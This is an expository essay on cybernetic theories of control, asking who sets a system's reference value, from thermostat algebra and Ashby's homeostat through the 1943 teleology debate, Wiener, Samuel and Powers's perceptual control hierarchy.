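# Who Sets the Reference Values in Cybernetic Accounts of Collective Control

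## Feedback loops and the value they hold to

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in a 1948 book, after the Greek word for steersman. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system senses the result of its action and corrects the next one. A helmsman who watches the compass and moves the rudder uses feedback, as does a body that sweats in the heat. From the 1940s, researchers extended the idea from guns and amplifiers to nervous systems, and then to firms, economies and governments.

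Every cybernetic account of control includes a value that the system holds to, such as a compass bearing, a body temperature, or a rate of inflation. Engineers call it the reference value, or setpoint. Cybernetics explains fairly precisely how a system stays near its reference value despite outside influences, but a standing objection is that it leaves out how the value is chosen. The omission hardly matters for a heater, because the owner chooses the temperature. It matters much more when a theorist describes a whole society as a control system, because the theorist then has to explain who set the reference value and who can change it.

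### The parts of a loop

A room thermostat contains everything the theory needs. The sensor, a thermometer, measures the air temperature, which is the controlled variable. A comparator subtracts the measured temperature from the reference value on the dial, and the difference is the error. The heater puts out more heat as the error grows, and the gain is the strength of that response per degree of error. Outside influences such as an open window, a frost or a crowd of guests also change the temperature, and these are called disturbances. The heater's output changes the temperature that the thermometer reads, which closes the loop.

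A little algebra shows where the room settles. Let q be the temperature of the room and r the reference value. Let d, the disturbance, be the temperature that the room would have with the heating off, and let o be the number of degrees that the heater adds. Then

q = o + d

and, with a gain of G,

o = G(r − q).

Putting the second equation into the first gives q = G(r − q) + d. Collecting the terms in q gives q(1 + G) = Gr + d, and so

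q = (Gr + d)/(1 + G).

*Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) summarises the psychological theory that behaviour serves to control what an organism perceives. It derives a more general version of this equation, with separate constants for the sensor, the output and the surroundings. When the other constants are 1, the general version reduces to this one, which describes only the steady state. Delays make the full equations more complicated, and a cheap household thermostat, which only switches the heater on and off, makes the temperature swing around its resting point instead of settling there.

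Take a gain of 99, a dial at 20 °C and a freezing day on which the unheated room would stand at zero. The room settles at 1980/100, or 19.8 °C. An error of 0.2 degrees remains, and 99 times 0.2 is exactly the 19.8 degrees of heating that keep the room where it is. If the weather turns mild, so that the unheated room would stand at 10 °C, the temperature rises only to 19.9 °C. Ten degrees of disturbance have moved it by a tenth of a degree. Weaker loops do much worse:

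| Gain | Dial at 20, d = 0 | Dial at 20, d = 10 | Dial at 30, d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 9 | 18 | 19 | 27 |
| 99 | 19.8 | 19.9 | 29.7 |

When the gain is high, changing it has little effect. Doubling it from 99 to 198 would shift the room's temperature by less than a tenth of a degree. Powers and colleagues recount that H. S. Black, an engineer at Bell Labs, was on the Lackawanna ferry one morning in August 1927 when he saw a use for this. With enough negative feedback, a telephone amplifier would perform almost identically even as its vacuum tubes aged.

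With the dial at 30 °C, the same loop holds the room at 29.7 °C, missing by one per cent as it did at 20 °C (see the last column of the table). Gain determines how closely the loop holds a value, but nothing in the loop determines whether 20 or 30 is the right value to hold. Powers and colleagues call the reference signal and the disturbance the two independent variables of the system. In the equation, the dial setting and the weather are both inputs from outside the loop.

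The effect of a feedback loop depends on what it measures as well as on its reference value. A thermostat above a radiator will keep the air around it at 20 °C and register no error, even while people at the far end of the room are cold.

### Regulation and goal-setting

Regulation is holding a variable near a given reference value, or within given limits, despite disturbances, while goal-setting is choosing or revising that value. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby distinguished the two with a diagram in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). In it, a regulator (R) responds to each disturbance, and a controller "whom R must obey" chooses the outcome that the regulator brings about. If the regulator is perfect, the controller can order a sequence of outcomes and each will occur, whatever the disturbances.

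Ashby concluded that control may depend on regulation, since disturbances undo a controller's orders when it has no competent regulator. The diagram also implies that a perfect regulator can deliver any outcome on the list, so how well it regulates doesn't show that the outcome is a good one. This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to derive purposes from feedback.

The general objection is that a theory of feedback explains regulation but not how to choose the reference value. Regulation succeeds to the extent that it reduces error. Error is the distance from the reference value, so reducing the error is never evidence for or against the value itself. A more accurate thermometer and a stronger heater bring a room to 30 °C as readily as to 20 °C, and if 30 °C makes the occupants ill, the better equipment makes them ill more reliably. Someone could understand the loop completely and still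 not know what temperature to set. The first philosophical critics of cybernetics made a version of this objection about a target-seeking torpedo.

An engineer would naturally fix this by adding a second loop that sets the reference value of the first. A computer in the basement, for example, might turn every dial in the building up or down to keep the monthly fuel bill near a budget. Powers and colleagues build their whole psychology this way. The knee-jerk reflex automatically resists any disturbance of its input, but a higher centre in the brain can move the leg without overpowering the reflex. It changes the reflex's reference signal, and the reflex then produces the movement. Everyday actions follow the same pattern. A man presses a button to ring a bell, and rings the bell so that Aunt Mary will open the door.

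Such hierarchies explain well why the reference value is 20 degrees (the budget required it), but they leave the budget unexplained. However many loops an engineer adds, no higher loop supplies the reference value of the top one, so the objection still applies to that value.

Leading cyberneticians knew this. Before anyone can discuss regulation, Ashby wrote, "we must know what is important and what is wanted". An incubator has to stay hot and a refrigerator cold for reasons that lie outside both machines, and he assumed throughout his book that such outside considerations had already fixed the goal. Wiener went further and considered the neglect of ends a national failing. In a passage from *The Human Use of Human Beings* that the blog post *QOTD : a lack of “know-what”* (2011) reproduces, he contrasted American "know-how" with "know-what", the quality by which people determine their purposes.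 His example was a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player-piano and, it was clear within a week or two, was overwhelmingly interested in the mechanism and not particularly in the music.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reviewed definitions of control from military doctrine, management, psychology and engineering. They found that the definitions shared the idea of a process for achieving desired outcomes, with no connection to why anyone desires those outcomes.

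The objection is correct about what the equation contains, and Ashby conceded it in print. How much the concession matters remains open. It doesn't matter to the designer of incubators, because a farmer outside the incubator can say what temperature the eggs need. A writer who applies the same theory to a country has to find the person who corresponds to the farmer.

### Where a value came from, who can change it, and whether it is good

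People who ask "Who sets the reference value?" may want to know where the value came from, who has the power to change it now, or whether it is a good value. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to the others.

Suppose an office thermostat is still at its factory setting of 20 °C, and the staff are cold. An engineer at the factory may have copied that value from an older model. The building manager has the code that unlocks the dial but has never thought about the setting. Whether 20 °C is a good value depends on the staff, the fuel bill and what the office is for, not on where the setting came from or who can change it.

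People make predictable mistakes when they reason from a value's origin. They conclude that nobody can change a value because nobody chose it, though the manager could change it in ten seconds. They also conclude that a value is right because the proper authority chose it. A disreputable origin can make a value seem wrong, but a setting that someone copied out of laziness may suit the room very well.

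The question of who set a reference value may also have no answer. Natural selection gave human beings a normal body temperature of about 37 °C. Nobody chose this value and no vote can change it, yet doctors can confidently say that it is good for the patient. The three questions can have different answers for a room, a body and a country, which is a reason to ask them separately each time.

### Requisite variety

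Ashby's best-known result, the law of requisite variety, is that a regulator needs as many effective responses as there are kinds of disturbance. If it has fewer, it must sometimes give the same response to disturbances that call for different ones, and some of their effect then reaches the variable it regulates.

Ashby proved this with a table. The rows are disturbances, the columns are the regulator's possible responses, and each cell holds the outcome. If no outcome appears twice in a column, a regulator with three responses to nine disturbances can reduce the number of outcomes to no fewer than nine divided by three, or three. Measuring variety by logarithms turns this division into subtraction, so the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses. A press photographer, for example, needs a camera with at least twenty settings to get similar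 negatives of twenty subjects that all differ in distance and light.

The law of requisite variety is weaker than its fame suggests. Heylighen and Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, point out that a system also has passive buffering, like the thick walls that keep a house warm on a cold night before the heater does anything. With buffering, a regulator may manage with fewer responses than there are disturbances. Their example is a bacterium that copes with many foods and poisons just by raising or lowering the rate of its random movements. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called the principle a limited tautology and warned that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook workable controllers. Ashby had already partly conceded the charge of tautology, writing that the law owes nothing to experiment because it is a statement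 about how one can arrange a rectangular table. It is safest to use the law to check claims that a regulator can cope, and to ask about buffering before believing the result.

The law assumes that somebody has already chosen a goal by marking certain outcomes as acceptable. Without that choice, there is no way to say whether the regulator has succeeded. Another of Ashby's tables illustrates this with five disturbances, four responses and outcomes labelled with letters. The regulator can always force outcome *a*, can force *b* against only some disturbances, and can never produce *c*. The table therefore shows a goal-setter that aiming for *c* would be a waste of effort. But the regulator can also always force *d*, and counting responses gives no reason to prefer *a* to *d*.

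### Why a society is the harder case

An organism nearly supplies its own list of acceptable outcomes. Ashby defined survival as keeping certain essential variables, such as temperature, within limits. A mouse stays within those limits if it turns its head or loses an ear, but not if a cat tears it into four pieces. Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher of medicine, contrasted organisms with societies in a lecture published in English as *The Problem of Regulation* (2012). He argued that in an organism there is, strictly speaking, no difference between existence and ideal, or between existence and norm, so the relation between an illness and its remedy is radically different in an organism and in a society. Doctors may disagree about how to treat a fever, for example, but seldom about whether the patient should be well.

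A country can lose a province, a monarchy or a religion, and its citizens disagree politically about whether it has survived the loss. Even if they agreed, the goal of survival would do little to determine the country's other goals. A country can survive at many different levels of unemployment, for example, and people argue at elections about which level it should aim for.

Unlike the incubator, which has its farmer, a society also has no single designer outside it. Chin and colleagues distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to reach it, and they allow the two to overlap to any degree. In a society they overlap almost entirely. The people who would choose the reference value are among those who sense and act, and they live with the temperature. They also want different temperatures, and several of them may adjust the heating at once, which the equation for a single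 controller does not cover.

There is reason to doubt that a ruler can be the outside designer. Ashby tried his law on the hardest example of his time, the common opinion that Hitler's control over Germany was total. He reckoned that, as a regulator, one man has the capacity of one man "and no more". He added that the future would have to test the claim, and that its chief virtue was to be exact and uncompromising. The claim omits what a ruler gains from subordinates who regulate on his behalf, which Ashby's own diagram of controller and regulator allows for. Even so, it is a reason for caution about official targets. A thermostat acts on the number on its dial, but a government can announce a figure that no ministry, firm or household acts on. A society can also hold some quantity steady for decades at a level that nobody ever announced.

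## The target-seeking torpedo and the purpose it serves

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* that some machines have purposes and that others, such as clocks, do not. They described a torpedo that steers itself towards its target as intrinsically purposeful. Philosophers soon asked whether the purpose belonged to the torpedo or to the people who fired it.

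*The Birth of Cybernetics* recounts that during the Second World War, Wiener and Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that closes the gap between the present state and an intended one.

According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), the philosopher Christian Wolff coined "teleology" in 1728 for the part of natural philosophy that explains things by their ends. When Rosenblueth and colleagues were writing, scientists distrusted such explanations because they seemed to put a cause after its effect, as if hitting a ship later could make the torpedo turn now. Feedback removes this difficulty because the torpedo turns in response to an error it has already sensed. Rosenblueth's group therefore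 kept the word "teleology" but restricted it to behaviour under negative feedback, in which an object's remaining distance from its goal controls what it does next.

### How the 1943 paper classifies behaviour

The 1943 paper defines behaviour as any change of an object in relation to its surroundings that an outside observer can detect. The definition deliberately excludes the object's internal structure. The paper then divides behaviour into types through a series of two-way choices.

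In active behaviour the object supplies the energy, whereas a thrown stone is passive. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and random otherwise. A goal is a final condition in which the object "reaches a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. Some purposeful behaviour uses feedback along the way. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to correct the movement, but an amoeba keeps adjusting to the source it follows. A cat chasing a mouse also predicts, since it runs towards where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a higher order of prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the stone's path as well as the target's.

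The authors compare four machines to show when reaching a goal is part of how a machine works. The designer of a roulette wheel intends it to have no goal. A clock has a use and runs in an orderly way, but its hands move towards no particular final position. A gun can serve a definite purpose, but someone can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how it works. The target-seeking torpedo differs from all three because signals from the target change its course while it runs. Without those signals, it would go where its crew had pointed it, like an ordinary torpedo.

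The best evidence that one analysis fits both machines and animals is that both can fail in much the same way. A machine that steers towards a moving light may overshoot, correct too hard, overshoot further on the other side and finally miss. A patient with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but as the patient brings a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

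The 1943 definition of purpose is much looser than this comparison, since it requires only that someone could interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal. The paper calls the definition relatively vague, "and hence operationally largely meaningless", but keeps the concept of purpose because it is useful. It also classes a snake's strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, just after stating that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback. Carradore (2013), in *Cibernetica e ordine sociale*, a study of cybernetics and social order, calls the introduction of purpose a delicate step because it implies that the agent anticipates the end it is to reach. The 1943 definition leaves open whether the torpedo or the person watching it does the anticipating.

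### Taylor's objections and the reply

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, objected to nearly every term. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) pointed out that, under the paper's definition, a perfectly still object "behaves" if the things around it move. He also noted that calling two things correlated ordinarily means only that they stand in some mutual relation, which makes a goal very easy to find. A car that breaks down outside a church has reached a definite relation to the church, and the definition gives no reason to deny that the church was its goal.

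Taylor's more serious difficulty was how to identify an inanimate object's goal without tacitly relying on what people want from it. During the war, German acoustic torpedoes steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers, so Allied ships began towing noise-makers behind them. When a torpedo ran to the noise-maker, its steering had worked perfectly, but the crew that had fired it counted a failure. We can call this a miss only if we know that the German navy wanted the torpedo to hit the ship.

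An observer can still learn what the torpedo steers by from its behaviour alone. If it turns to follow a moving noise but does not respond when a silent hull moves, it is steering by noise. Powers later made this procedure a standard test, in which the observer disturbs a variable and sees whether the system opposes the change. The test identifies what the loop controls, so a goal in this narrow sense is a fact about the torpedo and not just the observer's interpretation. But moving the noise would not reveal the wider goal of sinking enemy ships.

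Taylor also raised the case of people who look for things that do not exist. An alchemist who spends his life searching for the philosopher's stone has a purpose, but no signals can reach him from a stone that isn't there. This is a good objection to the 1943 definition, which makes a goal a relation to some other object or event. It has little force against the loop equation, in which the reference value is a setting within the system. A thermostat set to 40 °C in a house with a feeble heater has a definite reference value, even though the room will never reach it.

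Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied to Taylor in October of the same year, without Bigelow, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They complained that he seemed to object emphatically to nearly everything in the original paper and had offered no account of purpose himself. Their main example, which *The Things We Do* quotes, was a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it makes to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether it is driven by a human being or by mechanical sensors and controls. They saw no ground for applying "purpose" to the first car but not the second when both show the same observable behaviour.

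The man on the road has to dodge the car whether or not it has a driver, but if the police stopped it and found no driver, they would start looking for whoever had set the controls. The example therefore supports Rosenblueth and Wiener on how to predict and describe the car, but not the stronger idea that no further question about purpose remains.

In his rejoinder, Taylor accepted the criticism and supplied the missing account. He proposed that behaviour is purposeful when an agent desires something and believes that the behaviour will help to bring it about. The belief may be tacit. A man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor also remarked that an agent can know his own purpose without watching his own behaviour, but usually has to watch other people's behaviour to find out theirs. He thought the cybernetic view was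 less new than it looked, since R. B. Perry had published virtually the same thesis in 1917, including the examples of the thermostat and the steam-engine governor.

By then the two sides were defining different things. Taylor wanted to know what makes it true that someone has a purpose, and his answer was desire and belief. Rosenblueth and Wiener wanted to define a class of behaviour that an experimenter could recognise in a cat or a gun turret. Taylor's definition excludes the torpedo because it requires a desire, but it doesn't explain what a desire is or why a machine could not have one.

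### Jonas on serving a purpose and having one

The philosopher Hans Jonas tried to explain this in *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953) by distinguishing between serving a purpose and having one. A hammer serves the purpose of driving nails, but the carpenter has the purpose. Jonas thought that Rosenblueth and colleagues had blurred the two. They denied that a clock is purposeful, on the grounds that its purpose lies in its designer and user, but they called the torpedo purposeful even though the same is true of it. Feedback improves how a torpedo carries out its task, but the task is still the navy's.

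A cybernetician could answer that an animal also consists of sense organs connected to muscles by a loop, so if the torpedo has no purpose, neither does the cat. Jonas replied that sensing and acting are not enough to give even the cat a purpose. Hunger makes the mouse a goal, since a well-fed cat may see the same mouse and stay where it is. Appetite and fear connect what an animal perceives to what it does, and they make some objects worth chasing and others worth running from.

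Jonas then traced these feelings to a need that he thought no machine had. An organism must keep taking in matter and renewing itself or it dies, whereas a feedback mechanism still exists when it is switched off. For Jonas, an animal is concerned with its own continuation because its existence depends on what it does, and all its other purposes come from that concern.

Jonas's argument succeeds against the torpedo. Nothing that happens to the torpedo is good or bad for it, and when it blows up it has done what its makers intended. But the first step of the argument proves less than it seems to, because something can serve another's purposes and also have its own, as a sheepdog does. Even if engineers gave a machine its goal, the goal may also be the machine's, and Jonas has to rely on need and concern to rule this out.

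It is fairly easy to build a machine that needs something. Around 1949 the British neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter made small wheeled robots, called tortoises, that returned to a lighted hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. Jonas could fairly answer that a tortoise with a flat battery can start again after ten years on a shelf, while a starved animal cannot. That is a real difference, but it is a difference in fragility. A candle flame also exists only while it keeps burning, and it draws in the wax and air it needs, yet nobody supposes that it cares about going out. Jonas has to add feeling to need, and he offers no evidence of feeling that an outside observer could check. His argument will convince readers who already think that hunger is more than a low reading on a gauge, but it gives others little reason to change their minds.

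The best cybernetic reply is the narrower claim that "purpose" in the 1943 sense describes how behaviour is organised around a final condition, not whether anything is wanted. Gaian Systems' *CCI 2.1. Organism and Artifact* interprets the 1943 paper as a proposal for the uniform analysis of behaviour, not as a reduction of organisms to artefacts. The text largely supports this interpretation. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that the functional study of machines and organisms, meaning the study of their inner organisation, reveals deep differences, but added that no qualitative difference calling for separate methods had appeared so far. On this reading, Jonas refutes a claim they did not make.

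The defence is harder to make because the paper bases the concept of purpose on "the awareness of 'voluntary activity'" and calls the purpose of a voluntary act a physiological fact. In the paper's account, a person who decides to drink doesn't command particular muscles to contract. The person selects the purpose, and the movement follows automatically. The torpedo's steering also follows automatically, but only after someone has selected the target and fired, so the torpedo doesn't make the selection that the paper includes in a voluntary act.

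### Wiener's doubts and Samuel's refutation

By 1950, Wiener had come to consider choosing a purpose more important than knowing how to achieve it. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he called the first "know-what" and the second "know-how", and complained that newspapers had made a great deal of American know-how since the atomic bomb.

Ten years later, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener described what happens when people build the wrong purpose into a machine. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compared him to the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. He added that the boy might have drowned before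 finding the counter-spell if he had needed to look it up in the library.

Speed is essential to the argument because people can in principle criticise and correct any machine, but may do so too late. When a machine acts too fast for anyone to step in, Wiener wrote, its users had better be quite sure that the purpose they have put into it is the one they really desire. The torpedo and the noise-maker are already an example, since the designers wanted to hit ships but built the torpedo to seek noise, and no one could correct it after launch.

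One of Wiener's examples was a program that played draughts (checkers) and had learned to beat the man who wrote it. He took it as evidence that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations. The man who wrote it, Arthur Samuel of IBM, published a refutation in *Science* the same year. A machine is not a genie and has no will, Samuel insisted, and apart from the occasional malfunction nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Whatever intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or subsidiary ones that it derives by rules the programmer specified. He was quite willing to imagine programs that revise their own rules, or machines that design better machines. Even then, he argued, each would need instructions on how to proceed, and no chain of instructions would ever amount to a will. (Ashby had by this time built a machine that altered its own settings.)

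Samuel was right that the draughts program's goal came from him. He had told it to win, and that goal never changed. But "put in" can describe a move that the programmer chose or a move that follows from his learning rules in a way he could not foresee, and Samuel had put in the moves that beat him only in the second sense. His conclusion also does not answer Wiener, whose factory owner is ruined by an instruction that he gave himself. Samuel's refutation concerns where the goal came from, while Wiener was worried about whether it was a good one and whether anybody could change it in time.

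Samuel also argued that anyone who believes a machine could develop a will must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. He refused to accept the second. But people also inherit drives and acquire other aims from parents and teachers, and most people would still say that a grown woman's ambitions are her own. It is hard to see how she could have a will if receiving goals from outside rules one out, and if it doesn't, Samuel needs some other reason to deny a will to the machine.

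Nobody needs to settle this for the torpedo, because engineers made it steer towards noise, a captain decided when to fire it, and after that no one could change its aim. An organism has no engineer or captain, which is why Jonas located its purposes in its needs and why "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" only describes its behaviour. Jonas objected to the cybernetic picture of society as a network for exchanging information, because it leaves out what the information is about and why anyone should want it. The members of a society have needs and purposes in his full sense, but they don't all have the same ones. Someone who says that a country pursues a goal may mean that its members share the goal, or only that some of them have managed to direct the rest towards it.

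## Ashby's homeostat, a machine that changes its own settings

In the 1940s Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that could recover from being wired wrongly by changing its own connections. By contrast, nobody could change how a torpedo steered once it was in the water, so if an engineer had wired its rudder backwards, it would have turned away from every ship until its fuel ran out. TIME's *Science* column compared the homeostat to four storage batteries set in a square, with a small magnet swinging over each, and reported that Ashby thought it the closest thing yet to a synthetic human brain.

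In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) wanted to explain how a nervous system can be a mechanism and still learn. His standard case was a kitten meeting a fire for the first time. It may sniff at the fire, stalk it or walk almost into it, whereas an experienced cat sits where its skin is neither too hot nor too cold. The kitten's genes do not specify that distance and nobody adjusts its nerves, so Ashby needed a mechanism that could change itself for the better.

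### How the machine works

Each of the four units puts out a current roughly proportional to how far its magnet has swung from the centre, and sends it to the other three. The incoming currents pass through coils that push the receiving magnet to one side or the other. On the way, one component sets what fraction of each current arrives and another sets which way it pushes. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, which describes a later version that moves about, gives an equation of motion that for four units comes to

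acceleration of magnet i = h(aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + aᵢ₃x₃ + aᵢ₄x₄) − j × (velocity of magnet i).

Here each x is the deviation of one magnet, each a is the strength and direction of one unit's effect on another (or on itself), and h and j are constants, with j representing friction. The sixteen a's determine whether the magnets settle. For example, if a unit is connected only to itself and its a is negative, a magnet pushed to the right moves back to the left and comes to rest at the centre. If its a is positive, the magnet swings further and further out, which Ashby called a runaway.

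Ashby could set these values by hand or let a stepping switch in each unit set them. Each switch has 25 positions, and each position connects a different set of values, which Ashby took from a published table of random numbers and wired in beforehand. The machine therefore steps through a fixed list and makes no random choices while it runs. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and the unit's switch moves from position to position until the magnet comes back. The four switches together give 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations.

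In one recorded run Ashby used only two units. He controlled the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand and left the effect of unit 2 on unit 1 to a switch. The pair was stable at first. When he pushed magnet 2 to one side, magnet 1 moved the same way, its current pushed magnet 2 back, and both returned to the centre. Then he reversed the connection he controlled. Each magnet now drove the other further out, until magnet 1 passed its limit and its switch moved on by one position. The new setting happened to be stable. When Ashby pushed magnet 2 again, magnet 1 moved the opposite way, because the switch had reversed the effect of unit 2 on unit 1. This cancelled his own reversal. He reversed his connection again, and the switch moved three times before the magnets came to rest.

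Ashby also tried complications he had not thought of when he built the machine. He joined two magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they could move only together, and the system became unstable until the switches reached a setting that worked. When he gently removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, because the new setting worked only with the fibre in place.

### A fast loop and a slow one

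Ashby called a system of this kind ultrastable. Its fast feedback loop continuously corrects small displacements, much as a thermostat does. Its slow loop changes the fast loop's settings, but only when a variable passes a limit. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System* reproduces Ashby's definition, in which the slow loop works intermittently and "at a much slower order of speed". The difference in speed matters because it takes time to find out whether each setting is stable.

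A thermostat has only the fast loop. If an electrician connects it in reverse, so that the heater comes on when the room is too warm, it will keep heating the room for as long as it has power. Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot. If a mechanic connected an automatic pilot the wrong way round to the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll an aircraft, it would keep increasing any roll and never correct itself. A homeostat in its place would also increase the roll at first, but at a large enough angle its switches would start stepping through settings until one brought the wings level. This might happen too late to save the aircraft. For a living thing, Ashby therefore placed the limits that trigger a change inside the limits that kill.

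The slow loop saves the designer a great deal of work. To make an ordinary linear system of a thousand variables stable, someone has to adjust at least a thousand parameters together, whereas Ashby estimated that an ultrastable one needs about six general specifications. The drawback is that the search takes time. If a fraction p of the settings is stable and the trials are independent, the search takes 1/p trials on average, which is two when half the settings are stable and a million when one in a million is. Ashby knew that stability gets harder to achieve as a system gains variables, and several of his later chapters deal with systems for which the plain method is inadequate. The method also doesn't guarantee success. In a lecture on ultrastability, Di Paolo (2006) says that the system will have adapted if it finds a new equilibrium.

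Ashby went further and argued that living organisms must be ultrastable. If a drug slows a frog's heart in every test one day and speeds it up in every test the next morning, something that stayed constant all day must have changed overnight. Likewise, an animal that switches from one regular way of behaving to another must contain something that changes in steps. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that the steps are part of a blind search that ends when the animal is out of trouble. Ashby assumed this trial and error, so only experiments on animals can show how much of learning works this way.

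### Where the limits come from

Blood sugar is one of the essential variables on which an animal's survival depends, and it should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. When it falls too far, adrenaline makes the liver release glucose and the animal gets hungry. When it rises too far, insulin makes the liver take up glucose, and the kidneys excrete some.

The homeostat can change how it keeps its magnets within limits, but it cannot change the limits. Ashby chose the 45-degree limit when he built the relays. The builders of the mobile version likewise chose some of its units as essential variables and set their upper and lower bounds. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* says that one may interpret such values as a goal or ideal, and that the machine's changes are adaptive relative to them. If Ashby had set the limits around another position, the same search would have led the magnets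 there.

In Ashby's examples, whoever can alter a system's limits or its sensor can change its goal. Suppose that an ultrastable system keeps its input between 0 and 10, and that its sensor converts some outside quantity a into an input of 5a − 20. The input stays within limits only while a is between 4 and 6, so the system seeks 5. If someone leaves the limits alone but replaces the sensor with one that delivers 5a + 5, a must stay between −1 and 1, and the system seeks 0. Similarly, putting a red filter in front of a machine that seeks bright light makes it seek red places, and a green filter makes it seek green ones.

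Ashby also trained the machine. If he pushed magnet 1 and saw magnet 2 move the same way, he forced magnet 3 past its limit. After two of these punishments, the switches had reached a setting in which magnet 2 moved the opposite way, as he wanted. He had left the limits at 45 degrees but made sure that the unwanted behaviour led to a magnet exceeding its limit.

Ashby (1956) argued that a machine able to use information from its own experience can come to show more design than its designer gave it, so its true designer is the original one together with the environment. This is true of the homeostat's settings, since Ashby did not know beforehand which would suit the glass fibre. But he alone set the limits, so Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in still holds for them.

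Ashby wrote that an animal's species determines both its essential variables and their limits, which he attributed to genes shaped by natural selection. A mutation that made an animal change its behaviour shortly before some variable reached a fatal level would slightly improve its chances of survival, and a long series of such mutations could produce an ultrastable nervous system. Animals that changed their behaviour too late left fewer descendants, so the limits arose without a builder or anyone else choosing them.

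### The top of Powers's hierarchy

William Powers, who founded perceptual control theory, gave reference values a larger role than Ashby did, because each loop in his hierarchy sets them for the loops below. Powers (1960) proposed six orders of loops, and his 1973 book, *The Control of Perception*, has a chapter on each of the first five and one on higher levels. By 2011 Powers and colleagues listed eleven levels, from the intensity of a sensation at the bottom to "system concepts" such as physics, government or the self at the top. For example, a woman's idea of herself as honest sets the principle that she pays her debts, the principle sets the task of writing a cheque, and the task sets the positions her hand moves through.

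Something still has to set the reference values at the top of the hierarchy. In 1960 Powers proposed that noise, or the random action of a separate system, sets them. This idea became the reorganizing system, which Powers and colleagues describe as adopting Ashby's idea of random change. The system compares "intrinsic" variables, such as body temperature, with reference levels that the organism inherits. While there is an error, it randomly changes the connections of the nervous system. These changes slow down and stop as the error shrinks.

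Animals do seem to hold some of these variables steady by whatever behaviour it takes. Powers and colleagues cite experiments in which rats got all their food by pressing a lever, and the number of presses needed for each gram ranged from 20 to 1,000. The rats went on eating 20 to 25 grams a day, even when that took at least 20,000 presses. This is good evidence that rats control their food intake, but little evidence of how people acquire their principles. Powers and colleagues call their levels tentative, especially the highest, where the question of ends arises.

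Even if the theory is right, inherited values leave much of how a person lives undetermined. Intrinsic error may rule out a way of life that starves or freezes a person, but a monk and a banker can both be warm and well fed. Reorganization would stop for either of them, so it can't explain why one chooses poverty and the other profit, except by where each man's search happened to end. Hunger strikers are a harder case. The theory predicts that as they starve, random changes will continue until one of them gets the strikers to eat, perhaps by changing the principle that keeps them from eating. Some strikers do give up, but others die with the principle intact. Powers could reply that reorganization did not find a solution in time, but that reply would fit almost any outcome.

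### Stopping the regress

Ashby and Powers face the same regress, because every higher loop they add has a reference value that also needs explaining. The chain of loops has to go on forever, end in something that is not a loop, or turn back on itself.

The simplest answer to the question of who sets the reference values is a designer. That is correct for the homeostat, which Ashby designed, but it raises the further question of where Ashby's own purposes came from.

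Natural selection is a better place to stop, because it has no reference value. Ashby pointed out that the dead cannot breed and that unstable arrangements tend to destroy themselves, so stable ones accumulate without anyone aiming for them. But this explains only why a value lasted. A taste for sugar that helped people when food was scarce may harm them when sugar is plentiful, and its long history is no reason to indulge it. Selection is also far too slow to have set recent values such as speed limits. Powers's noise has no such delay, but it makes a person's highest aims arbitrary, except where they lead to hunger or injury.

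Loops may also adjust one another, with none at the top. The homeostat does this to a limited extent. It has no master unit, each unit is part of the environment of the other three, and the switches stop only at a combination that keeps all four magnets within limits. People revise their principles in a similar way, giving up one that conflicts with several others and perhaps reconsidering those later. But several combinations may be stable, and the one the system reaches depends on where it started. Values can also be consistent with one another and still be bad, as in a well-run gang. And Ashby set each unit's limit, so mutual adjustment explains how the units reach a joint result but not the standard each one applies.

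Natural selection is therefore a convincing end to the chain for body temperature, but a principle seems more likely to come from some mixture of chance, teaching and mutual adjustment. Who can change a value now is a separate question, since Ashby could move his relay whether or not anyone could explain what had set his own reference values.

### Which variables are essential to a society

Ashby thought that his account applied to much of civilised life. In a car, he noted, the roof keeps the skin dry, the springs limit the stress on the bones, and the brakes prevent the much larger stress of a collision. His account explains fairly well why cars have springs, but not where people want to drive or why a country builds roads instead of railways.

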